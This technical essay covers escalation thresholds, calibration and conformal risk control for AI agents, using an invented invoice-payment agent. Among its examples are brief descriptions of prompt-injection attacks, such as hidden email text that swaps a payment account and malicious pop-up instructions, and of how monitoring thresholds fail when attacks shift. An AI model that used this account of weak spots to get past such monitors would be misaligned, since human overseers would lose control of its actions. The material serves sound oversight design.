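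*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) proposes applying the optimal rule outside the model, using the confidence the model states. This is the better design for the invoice agent, and it lets the company change the threshold without retraining or rewording anything. It doesn't repair bad estimates. When Moon corrected the models' confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than offering the models the option to say "I abstain".

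A designer who wants to train the model can build the costs into its training score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the required confidence. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − τ, which is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when p is above τ. At the invoice agent's required confidence of 95%, a correct payment would score 0.05 and a wrong one −0.95.

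### Costs that nobody can state

The most common objection to the rule is that nobody knows what an error costs. An accounts department, for example, might struggle to estimate the cost of annoying a supplier.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both costs for content moderation. They based the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error on the revenue a company would lose when customers left. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, compared with 5% for the invoice agent. Under Chow's rule, a moderator should then see only the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

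However, their cost formula counts every error twice. It adds the full cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches one, though either entry alone would be enough. This halves the break-even chance of error from 64% to 32%. Designers who write their own formula should test it by hand on a single case.

Some companies can't estimate these costs even roughly. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two alternatives that don't require cost estimates. The designer can either fix the highest acceptable error rate among executed decisions and maximize coverage, the share of cases that the agent handles alone, or fix the coverage and minimize the errors. They prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts cases below some level of risk and rejects those above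 it.

This makes it possible to work backwards from a target for errors or reviews to the cost per error it implies. Suppose the accounts manager will not put a price on a wrong payment but will fund 140 reviews a day. On the invented day above, that means a threshold of 3%, which is right only if a wrong payment costs $6/0.03 = $200. The manager can then judge whether $200 is plausible, which is much easier than naming a figure from nothing.

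Rough estimates are often good enough. If the true cost is $120 and the company believes it is $200, it sets the threshold at 3% and loses $120 a day, or about 5% of the total. If it believes the cost is $75, it sets the threshold at 8% and loses $36 a day. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would matter much more, and that can easily happen when the loss is a lawsuit or a data leak.

### Losses too large to average

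Chow's rule minimizes average cost, which makes sense when the company makes thousands of similar decisions and survives all of them. The rule is unsuitable when one error could bankrupt the company. For a loss of $50 million, it sets the threshold at an error probability of about one in eight million, and the company would need data from about a century of payments to check an estimate that small.

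Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply each decision's chance of avoiding irreparable harm, rather than adding up costs, to get the chance of avoiding it in every decision. If each of 1,000 payments a day carries a one in 100,000 risk of ruin, the company has a 99% chance of surviving a given day but only an 8% chance of surviving a year of 250 working days.

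Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep consulting a human mentor at a steady rate or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and whatever is safe in one case is almost as safe in similar cases, the agent can ask less and less often while its safety approaches the mentor's. Payment fraud violates the second condition because a forged invoice is designed to look like a genuine one. Decisions that could ruin the company should therefore be subject to a hard limit.

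### Decisions that affect each other

The rule treats each decision separately, which is a mistake when one cause can make many of them wrong. Suppose a supplier sends 40 invoices in a new layout, and there is a 4% chance that the agent misreads the layout and gets all 40 payments wrong. Each invoice's error probability is below the 5% threshold, so the agent pays them all, and the expected loss is 0.04 × 40 × $120 = $192. A single $6 review would have shown whether the agent could read the layout. An error across the whole group costs 40 × $120 = $4,800, so the threshold for reviewing one of its invoices is $6 / $4,800 = 0.125%. The agent should therefore group invoices that share a new layout or data source and apply the rule to the group.

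When reviewers' time is limited, whether to escalate one case also depends on the other cases. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the chance of error times the loss, minus the cost of the review. If a review costs $6, an invoice with a 4% chance of a $600 loss has an expected saving of $18 and should be reviewed before one with a 12% chance of a $60 loss, which has an expected saving of $1.20. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a review is useful only if the reviewer can do something about the error. If the only evidence of delivery is a warehouse record that the accounts reviewer can't open, the reviewer can't confirm the delivery, even when the risk of error is 30%.

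The proof behind this ranking assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the value of reviewing the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many cases it sends to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is right 97% of the time with 20 invoices a day but only 92% of the time with 140. At a threshold of 3%, the agent would send 140 invoices, but the formula gives a threshold of 13% for that workload. At 8%, the agent sends 20 invoices and the reviewer stays 97% accurate, for which the formula also gives 8%, so the threshold and the workload are consistent.

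## Estimating the chance of error and limiting harm from what is executed

A designer can get the estimates that a case threshold needs from several sources and check them against past outcomes. If the estimates prove unreliable, the designer can still use them in conformal risk control. This method takes any risk score, even one on the wrong scale, and finds a threshold that keeps the harm from executed actions within a set limit.

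### Four sources of a risk score

The first source is the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. If the invoice agent reads a smudged total as $1,450 and gives the "4" a probability of 55%, the payment may well be wrong. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) combines the token probabilities into one score. It takes the negative logarithm of each probability, which is large when the token was unlikely, and averages the largest tenth of these values. A sum over all tokens would penalize long answers, and a maximum would depend on a single token. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, a plain average over all tokens did about as well. Either average needs only one run, but the model's provider has to disclose the probabilities.

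Stated confidence is even easier to obtain. The agent includes a number in each proposal for how sure it is, and this works with any model. But the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not reflect what led to the decision.

The third source is agreement. The designer runs the model several times on the same case and counts how often it proposes the same action, which multiplies the cost. Somebody also has to define "the same", because two differently worded database queries can return identical results. For the invoice agent, a sensible definition is a matching payee, account and amount.

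Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Of the cases on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The models also stated a probability for each option, and these probabilities were more informative than the agreement. A conformal method applied to the averaged probabilities flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases that ended in unanimous error. Simple cut-offs on the same probabilities did about as well.

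The last source is a separate risk model, trained on past actions people have labelled as harmful or safe. It can be a second language model that reads the proposed action and its context, or a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations. Either needs many labelled mistakes, which a new agent won't have.

### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two separate ways. It ranks well if wrong decisions get a higher estimated chance of error than correct ones. It is calibrated if the estimates match the actual error rates, so that 5% of payments with a 5% estimate are wrong.

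Suppose one version of the invoice agent gives every payment a 2% chance of error, and 2% of payments are in fact wrong. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which payments to review, because they are all the same. Another version gives 20% to every correct payment and 40% to every wrong one. It ranks every wrong payment above every correct one, yet a 5% threshold would send them all to a person. The second version is still much better, because the company can fix the problem by moving the threshold to 30%, whereas no adjustment to the first version's scores would separate wrong payments from correct ones.

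The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### What an agent's confidence is worth

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey this field and add their own experiments. At every step, they asked agents how confident they were in the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. One model answered 300 questions by looking up articles, and two smaller models did simulated household chores with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows how well each score separated successful tasks from failed ones.

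| Score (AUROC) | Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | Chores, Qwen3.5-9B | Chores, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Stated confidence in each action so far, multiplied together | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken so far | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

On the chores, counting steps predicted failure better than either kind of stated confidence, because failing attempts tend to run to the step limit. Llama's stated probability was worse than guessing.

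The stronger model estimated its chance of success less accurately. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, but the average gap between stated probability and actual success rate was 25 percentage points for Gemini and 13 for Qwen.

Those figures concern whole tasks, but a case threshold applies to a single action. The chores provide some evidence about single actions too, because the simulator can determine whether an action moved the agent further from its goal. At the first such mistake, Qwen's average stated confidence in the action was 86% and Llama's was 84%. Llama's confidence gave almost no warning, because it was probably about as high for correct actions. About 96% of Llama's actions were correct, and it understated its accuracy by 11 to 13 points at the start and end of tasks, which puts its usual confidence near 84% too.

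A score designed for one kind of error can do better. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests a score for detecting when hidden text in an email or web page has changed a value in an agent's action, such as the account to be paid. The score is the value's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's own request. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 for recipients and accounts. A second score reached 0.93, but only because it used the attacker's text, which nobody has in practice.

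None of these studies compares all four sources on the same actions. A designer should run that comparison on the agent's own past decisions and include a trivial baseline, such as the step count or the invoice amount.

### Checking and correcting the estimates

To check calibration, the company groups past payments by their estimated chance of error and compares each group's average estimate with the share that turned out wrong. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. This error can be very large. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

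The company can correct a consistent bias by fitting a curve that converts stated estimates into observed error rates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which may give two cases the same estimate but never reverses their order.

Recalibration with a method such as isotonic regression cannot fix a score that fails to rank successes above failures. When Lin and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Llama's stated probability of success, its calibration error fell below 0.001, but only because the corrected forecast was close to 11% every time. The AUROC was 0.498, about the same as random guessing. A report on calibration should therefore always include a measure of ranking.

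Evidence about payments near the threshold, where accuracy matters most, builds up slowly. In the invented example of an ordinary day, 100 of the 1,000 executed payments have estimated error rates between 3% and 5%, so the audit of 50 includes about five of them. After 60 working days, the company has checked about 300 such payments and found perhaps 12 wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, so the company still can't tell whether these payments belong above or below a 5% threshold. Auditing more payments just under the threshold would help more than auditing more safe ones.

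The audit covers only executed payments, so for the estimates above the threshold, the company has to use the reviewers' verdicts on escalated invoices. Those verdicts are less reliable if the reviewers have seen the agent's proposal.

### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

An agent that acts on the cases it judges safe enough and abstains on the rest is doing selective prediction. The risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would achieve. Its designer sorts past cases from safest to riskiest, then plots the error rate among executed cases as coverage grows. These are the figures for the 1,040 invoices on the invented day:

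| Agent executes if the estimated chance of error is | Coverage | Wrong among all executed | Wrong among the last group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2% | 58% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| below 3% | 87% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| below 5% | 96% | 2.0% | 4% |
| below 8% | 98% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| anything | 100% | 2.4% | 20% |

A score that ranked no better than chance would give a flat line at 2.4%, because any selection of invoices would contain the same share of errors. A better ranking lowers the left side of the curve.

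One in five of the last 20 invoices is wrong, but executing them raises the overall error rate in the third column only from 2.1% to 2.4%, because that rate also includes the thousand safer payments before them. Designers should use the last column to choose a threshold, because it shows what they gain or lose by loosening the threshold further.

### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

A company may prefer to start from the amount of harm it will accept. Conformal risk control uses labelled past cases to find a threshold for that amount. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping.

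CORA checks each action before it happens, without changing the agent. A separate risk model reads the user's goal, the current screen, recent history and the proposed action, and gives a score s between 0 and 1. The model needs the action as an input because a tap on "Cancel" and a tap on "Confirm transfer" can come from the same screen. CORA executes the action if s is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise, a second model recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

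The risk model's score is not a probability, because about half of the model's training examples were harmful, far more than in real use, and the training gave the harmful ones extra weight. The conformal step helps here because it depends only on the labels and the order of the scores.

For each past action, the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and its score was at or below τ, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ can only add losses. With n labelled actions and a harm budget α, CORA chooses the largest τ for which

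(total loss + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen action as if it were harmful and executed. With a budget of 1% and 99 labelled actions, the condition is (total loss + 1)/100 ≤ 1%, so the threshold must be low enough that it would have let through no harmful actions. With 999 labelled actions, it may let through nine harmful actions. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the budget, so every action goes to a person.

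We can see why this works by imagining that we know the next action's label as well as the 999 we already have. We could then pick the largest threshold that lets through at most ten harmful actions among the 1,000. If the next action is drawn from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those ten is at most 1%. We set the real threshold by assuming the worst about the next action, so it can never be looser than this imaginary one.

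### What the budget does and doesn't promise

The 1% budget limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent executes only half of its proposals, all the harm comes from that half, so the error rate among executed actions may be 2%. Feng and colleagues do not make this distinction clear when they say that a 1% budget keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions.

The error rate among executed actions can be much higher than the rate across all cases. Chen and Li used the same method to decide which answers a mathematics model should submit, with a budget of 6.5%. On the harder of their two test sets, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems, which was within the budget. But it submitted only about 22% of its answers, so roughly one in four submitted answers was wrong. Chen and Li acknowledge that their bound does not apply to this second rate. A company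 that wants at most 2% errors among executed payments, and expects to execute half of them, should set the budget at 1% and then check that it does execute about half.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases a company might have drawn, so the rate of harmful executions can exceed the budget for any one set. With a 1% budget and 99 labelled cases, the true rate is above 2% about one time in seven. With 999 cases, that happens about once in 200. A stricter version sets the threshold so that the rate stays within budget with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. For a 1% budget, this takes about 300 labelled cases even if none of the executed ones was harmful.

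The past cases must be a random sample of everything the agent proposed, including the proposals it would have escalated, which the invoice audit leaves out. The simplest solution is to draw a few proposals at random each day, before applying the threshold, and have a person label them.

### Choosing the budget

Conformal risk control always picks the loosest threshold that fits the risk budget, which isn't always wise. Feng and colleagues tried several thresholds on 1,075 actions with a budget of 5%. At a threshold of 0.9, CORA executed 957 actions, of which 20 were harmful. At 0.952, the threshold chosen by the conformal rule, it executed 967, of which 26 were harmful, so six of the ten extra actions were harmful. Feng and colleagues call 0.952 optimal because it interrupts the user least while staying within budget, but few users would accept six more harmful actions to avoid ten interruptions.

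This choice also matters for the invoice agent. On the invented day, a budget of 2% of proposals allows about 21 wrong payments, which gives a threshold between 5% and 8%, roughly in line with the cost calculation. A budget of 2.5% allows 26, but the agent makes only about 25 errors even if it executes everything, so the rule would send nothing to review. Where it can, the company should work out the threshold from its costs first and treat the budget as a ceiling.

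The loss can also be measured in money, provided it has a maximum. The hard limits cap any payment the agent makes alone at $10,000. If the company will accept an average loss of $2 per proposal, the added 1 in the formula becomes $10,000, and $10,000/(n + 1) is no more than $2 only with at least 4,999 labelled cases. That is a lot of labelling for one threshold, but a lower payment limit would reduce it in proportion.

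### CORA's results

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 150 harmful phone tasks, such as sharing a password file or following instructions in a malicious pop-up, and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks they report:

| Method | Steps executed | Harmful executed steps, as a share of all steps | Harmful executed steps, as a share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 37.5% | 0.40% | 0.34% |
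| AutoGLM alone | 44.4% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 47.5% | 24.37% | 22.59% |
| CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% | 5.34% |

I would be careful about reading these results as showing that CORA lets agents do much more with about the same rate of harm. The paper calls the first column "goal achievement" but defines it as the share of steps executed, whether or not they achieved anything. In two rows, the last column is smaller than the one before it, which is impossible under the published definitions because executed steps are a subset of all steps. The rows probably don't all measure the same thing.

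The comparison on a second benchmark, MobileRisk, has a similar problem. CORA's F1 score was 66%, against 19% for a general-purpose model acting as a critic. But F1 rises with the share of harmful cases, and the published percentages imply that about half of CORA's test cases were harmful, compared with about one in twenty of the critic's, so the two scores are not directly comparable. CORA caught 76% of the harmful cases and also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

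The evidence about the budget itself is better, though mixed. With the 5% budget, harmful executions on the 1,075 actions came to 2.4%. Another test also included the results after the second model had handled the rejected actions, and there harm reached 5.67%, exceeding the budget. More actions were also executed in that test, so the second model presumably released some that the threshold had stopped. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so any later step that can release an action needs its own check.

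CORA used its second model in only 0.42% of steps on the harmless tasks. That is encouraging for everyday use, because most of what a phone agent does is harmless.

### When past cases stop being a guide

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Agents routinely violate this because steps in one task depend on each other, suppliers change their layouts, and software updates change the agent itself. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task together when they split their data and give more weight to past cases from the apps currently in use, but they don't claim that this restores the guarantee.

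Rahman and colleagues state that if the new cases differ from the old in a share d of the distribution, the harm rate can rise to at most α + d. So if 5% of invoices are of a kind the company has never labelled, a 1% harm budget only guarantees a harm rate of at most 6%. A control chart can show that the cases have changed, but the company needs new labels before it can trust the threshold again.

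Recalibrating on new labels restores the guarantee but doesn't make the score useful again, since calibration can always meet the guarantee by stopping nearly everything. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.76 to 0.39 when attackers no longer left the false value as plain text for the agent to copy. A single threshold set before the change let through false values in 4.8% of recipient and account fields on average, and in up to 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought this down to 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of the legitimate values.

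### Rare harms and hidden groups

A single budget for all errors does not protect against a rare and serious one. In the fraud example above, about 0.15% of changed bank details were fraudulent. With a harm budget of 1%, conformal risk control would let all of those frauds through and stay well within budget. A budget of 0.01% would be tight enough to prevent this, but it requires at least 9,999 labelled cases. This is another reason to keep such decisions under a hard limit.

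An average can also hide a high harm rate in one group. If a group makes up a share p of the cases, an overall budget α allows a harm rate of up to α/p within that group. For example, if scanned invoices are 10% of the total and the company sets an overall budget of 2%, up to 20% of scanned invoices could be paid wrongly without exceeding the budget.

Rahman and colleagues studied this in tool calls. A call that makes a payment might contain an account number, an amount and a message, and a false account number does far more damage than a false message. Fields that specify a destination, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall violation budget of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of them. In one benchmark, a method with an overall budget of 10% kept violations to 2.9% overall but let through every attacked recipient and account field.

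Their remedy is a separate threshold and budget for each role a field can play. This stopped all the attacks in their main comparison, where the overall budget let 6% succeed. But when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, agents completed only 25% of tasks under separate thresholds, compared with 35% under the overall budget. Most of the benefit came from separating the roles. When models and attacks changed without recalibration, ordinary fixed thresholds for each role met the budget as reliably as conformal ones.

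Separate budgets also need separate data. A role with n labelled fields can't have a budget below 1/(n + 1). Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, so a 1% budget for them alone was impossible. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk fields, but the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole, so the error rate for credentials could again exceed the budget.

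### Targets that no threshold can reach

Some companies will want a limit on the error rate among executed actions. Kotte shows when that is impossible without many escalations. If the agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the target α is lower, then any method must escalate at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of the cases. The best any score can do is to pick out only wrong cases, and this is how many it must remove. One model in Kotte's tests made errors on 24% of a name-extraction task, so a 10% target required it to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs.

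The invoice agent is wrong on 2.4% of the 1,040 invoices it handles a day. To reduce the error rate among executed payments to 1%, it must escalate at least 1.4% of invoices, or about 15 a day, and 15 is enough only if every escalated invoice is an error. With its actual score, even the 600 invoices ranked safest have an error rate of 1.4%, so the company would have to review well over 440 a day. A better score could eliminate many of those reviews. A company should calculate the minimum escalation rate before it promises an error rate, since the calculation requires only an estimate of μ.

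Proving that a target has been met is harder still. Kotte asked for 90% confidence that the error rate among accepted outputs was within targets of 5% to 20%. The best statistical method could certify 80 of the 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. On most tasks, the models were wrong too often. Newer models make fewer errors, so they should pass more often, but the same calculation applies to them.

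### Updating the threshold as results come in

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. After every case it moves the threshold a little:

new τ = old τ + γ × (α − loss)

Here γ is a small step size. With a 2% budget and a step of 0.01, each harmful execution lowers the threshold by 0.0098, and every other case raises it by 0.0002. One harmful execution therefore offsets 49 other cases, which keeps the long-run average of harmful executions near one in 50, or 2%, as long as the threshold doesn't reach the end of its range. That average includes the weeks after a sudden change when the rate is higher because the threshold hasn't yet adjusted.

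The method requires the result of every action the agent executes. Escalated cases count as zero loss without being checked, but executed payments must be labeled correct or wrong, and the invoice company checks only 50 of its 1,000 a day. If the software counted unchecked payments as correct, it would record only a twentieth of the errors. The threshold would keep rising until the measured error rate reached 2%, when the true rate would be 40%, so in practice the agent would soon pay every invoice. The company can instead count each audited error 20 times, which is right on average but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Neither approach accounts in time for errors that surface only when a supplier complains weeks later.

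Kotte's tests of adaptive updating gave mixed results. Under gradual change, it cut the share of violations from 60% to 4%. When the model moved abruptly to a different dataset, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, whichever of seven step sizes Kotte used. This is partly because the method controls errors per proposed case, which is a weaker target than the error rate among accepted outputs. A simpler explanation may be the printed formula, which has the wrong sign for scores like Kotte's that are higher for more reliable outputs, so it accepts more outputs after an error. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the failures are weak evidence about the method.

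Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the result of every case, whether or not the system accepted it, and certifies outputs only when the evidence supports the target. It correctly certified none of the 16 transfers. After a software update, the invoice company could likewise send a random sample of the agent's proposals to people for labelling and keep the threshold strict until the labels support a looser one.

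## Deciding during a long task as evidence accumulates

An agent can pay an ordinary invoice with one decision, but a disputed invoice may take it 50 steps. It reads the order, looks for the delivery note, emails the warehouse, compares the answers and finally pays or refuses, and it could escalate at any step. A threshold that suits a single decision works badly here because small risks add up and each step brings new evidence about how the task is going.

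### How risk adds up

If each step has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of doing harm at least once (1 − 0.99^50), and a 69-step task has a chance just over 50%. To keep the chance at 1% over 50 steps, the designer would have to limit each step's chance to about 0.02%, and conformal risk control needs at least 4,999 labelled steps for a limit that low.

False alarms add up in the same way. A check that wrongly flags 1% of steps will interrupt 39% of 50-step tasks in which nothing is wrong.

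Correlation between steps leaves the average number of harms at 0.5 per task but concentrates them in fewer tasks. If the agent mistakes one supplier for another in 1% of disputes and then gets every step wrong, 1% of tasks contain 50 harms each and the rest contain none. One early escalation in one of those tasks prevents dozens of harms, so correlation makes well-timed escalation more valuable.

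Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can greatly underestimate how often real agents complete a long task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. If failures were independent, the models would have completed 41% of the longest chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, because a chain's score ignores some of the earlier subtasks. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the rest.

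Mistakes also cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this may be because every step is more likely to be wrong in a hard task, so the ratio doesn't show how often one mistake causes the next. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

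It is harder to say whether risk rises or falls as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that the risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look the same as a falling risk. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk per step and half carry 0.1%. The average risk among runs that have not yet failed starts at 1.05% and drops to 0.63% after 50 steps and 0.34% after 100. No task has become safer, but the average drops because most of the hard ones have failed by then.

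Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao's results for five frontier models in one public dataset are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but they rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In a newer release of the dataset, the result depends on how the human working times were obtained. This evidence doesn't justify relaxing a threshold late in a task.

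The safest approach is to measure whole tasks. Conformal risk control then treats each past task as one case, with a loss of 1 if the agent did any harm in it. Dependence between steps no longer matters, but a 50-step task supplies one labelled case instead of 50.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War so that inspectors could stop testing a batch as soon as the evidence was strong enough. The test compares two explanations of the data. After each observation, the inspector multiplies a running ratio by the probability of that observation under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first. The test ends when the running ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

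Suppose an automatic check looks at every step of a disputed invoice. It flags 10% of steps in runs that will end well and 30% in runs that will end badly. A flag multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a clean step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, Wald's limits are approximately:

- upper limit: (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18, at which the agent escalates
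- lower limit: 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.105, at which the check clears the run

Three flags in a row give a ratio of 27, so the agent escalates. Nine clean steps in a row give 0.104, which clears the run. Most runs fall between these cases, and the test takes about 20 steps on average. A fixed-length test would need 33 steps for the same error rates.

Wald's calculation assumes that observations are independent and flag rates are known, which is seldom true of agents. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to agents by learning the ratio from past runs. A second model, the verifier, scores every step, and a simple classifier turns the scores so far into a ratio. The method sets the limit by recording the highest ratio in each successful past run and choosing a value that few of those peaks exceed. Because each peak is taken over a whole run, the limit accounts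 for the repeated checks during a run.

An ordinary threshold on a calibrated score doesn't account for repeated checks during a run. Calibration doesn't determine how many successful runs will receive a low score at some point, and a longer run has more chances to receive one. In a test on multi-step questions, the limit was set at stopping 40% of successful runs. A threshold on the verifier's raw scores stopped 60% of them, while E-valuator stopped 31% of them and 78% of the failing runs.

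An office that pays people to answer its alarms would want a false-alarm rate much lower than 40%. At 5%, the procedure needs at least 116 successful past runs before it can raise any alarm, and it would catch fewer failing runs. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new tasks differ from the old ones.

### A running estimate of success

Shaikh, whose formula for fallible reviewers appeared earlier, wrote mainly about a small "junior" model that can hand its work to a larger "senior" model partway through an answer. The junior keeps a running estimate of its chance of eventual success. The estimate starts at the junior's usual success rate, and each new piece of evidence updates it in the same way as Wald's ratio. The evidence might be how evenly the junior spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Shaikh learns how to convert such signals into probabilities of success from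 past answers that people or tests have marked right or wrong.

For the disputed invoice, suppose 95% of runs normally end well. The flags from the previous example then give these estimates:

| Checks so far | Wald's ratio | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% |
| One flag | 3 | 86% |
| One flag, then three clean steps | 1.4 | 93% |
| Three flags | 27 | 41% |
| Nine clean steps | 0.10 | 99.5% |

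The next question is how low the estimate must fall before the agent escalates. The earlier formula still applies, except that finishing alone now also costs the remaining computation, which raises the threshold:

escalate when estimated success < q − (escalation cost ÷ error cost) + (remaining compute cost ÷ error cost)

With a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, a $6 review and a $120 error, the first two terms of the threshold give 92%, as before. If each of the 50 steps costs two cents, the remaining compute raises the threshold by 0.8 percentage points at the start of the task and by nothing at the end. At 20 cents a step, finishing would cost $10, and the starting threshold would be just over 100%. The agent should hand the dispute over at once, because even a run without errors would cost more than the $9.60 expected cost of handing it over, which is $6 for the review plus $3.60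 for the reviewer's expected mistakes.

### The value of waiting

After one flag the estimate is 86%, so at two cents a step the agent should escalate under the formula. But the formula only compares handing over now with finishing without ever asking. The agent could also take a few more steps and then decide. Three clean steps would bring the estimate back to 93%, and the company would avoid the review.

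Waiting is useful because it lets the agent respond differently to good and bad news. It doesn't raise the estimate on average, because a sound estimate of 86% already accounts for both possibilities. If the later steps showed for certain whether the run had gone wrong, waiting would cost about $2.30 on average ($1 for computation, plus a 14% chance of a $9.60 handover), compared with $9.60 for escalating now. Real checks are less conclusive, so the actual saving is smaller.

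Shaikh finds the best rule by working backwards from the last step, where there is nothing left to learn and the simple formula applies. One step earlier, the rule compares the loss from escalating with the average loss from continuing, taken over the possible next signals. Repeating this calculation for each earlier step gives a threshold for every step.

In Shaikh's simulation, the junior answers 60% of questions correctly and the senior 90%. An error costs 1 unit, an escalation 0.15, and a token 0.002. The last column adds the cost of errors to the published compute costs.

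| Rule | Correct answers | Compute cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Closed-form threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The closed-form threshold starts at 83%, well above the junior's usual 60%, so it escalates 62% of questions after a single token. The best policy is to keep looking when another look uses almost no resources, so the optimal threshold stays between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and jumps to 75% at the end. A constant threshold tuned on past cases does nearly as well and is much easier to explain to an accounts department.

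The scores above 90% depend on the unrealistic assumption that the senior is equally reliable on every question. The timing results depend on another unrealistic assumption, that mistakes do no harm until the final answer. If the agent emails a supplier at step 12 or changes a record at step 20, the harm may come long before the last step. The agent should therefore decide whether to escalate before each such action, using the stricter final threshold.

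### What a poor estimate costs

Shaikh proves that when the agent uses the closed-form threshold, the extra cost of deciding from a faulty estimate is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between that estimate and the best one the evidence allows. If the invoice agent's estimates are off by five percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most 0.05 × $120 = $6 per dispute. At any other threshold, the bound has an additional term. Shaikh omitted this term from an earlier draft and published a counterexample to that version.

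The worst case is a failing run that looks like a successful one. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the failures in this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the junior needed more help.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule, but the simulation only partly supports this. Even with exact estimates, the closed-form threshold had a 29% higher loss than optimal stopping. The bound doesn't cover this gap because it only compares escalating now with finishing alone. A designer needs both good estimates and a rule that allows for waiting.

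### The first test on real models

Shaikh then tried the method on 257 short programming problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter one as the senior. The junior solved 62.3% of the problems and the senior 80.9%. The senior could fix only 54 of the junior's 97 failures, so even perfect escalation would have reached 83.3%.

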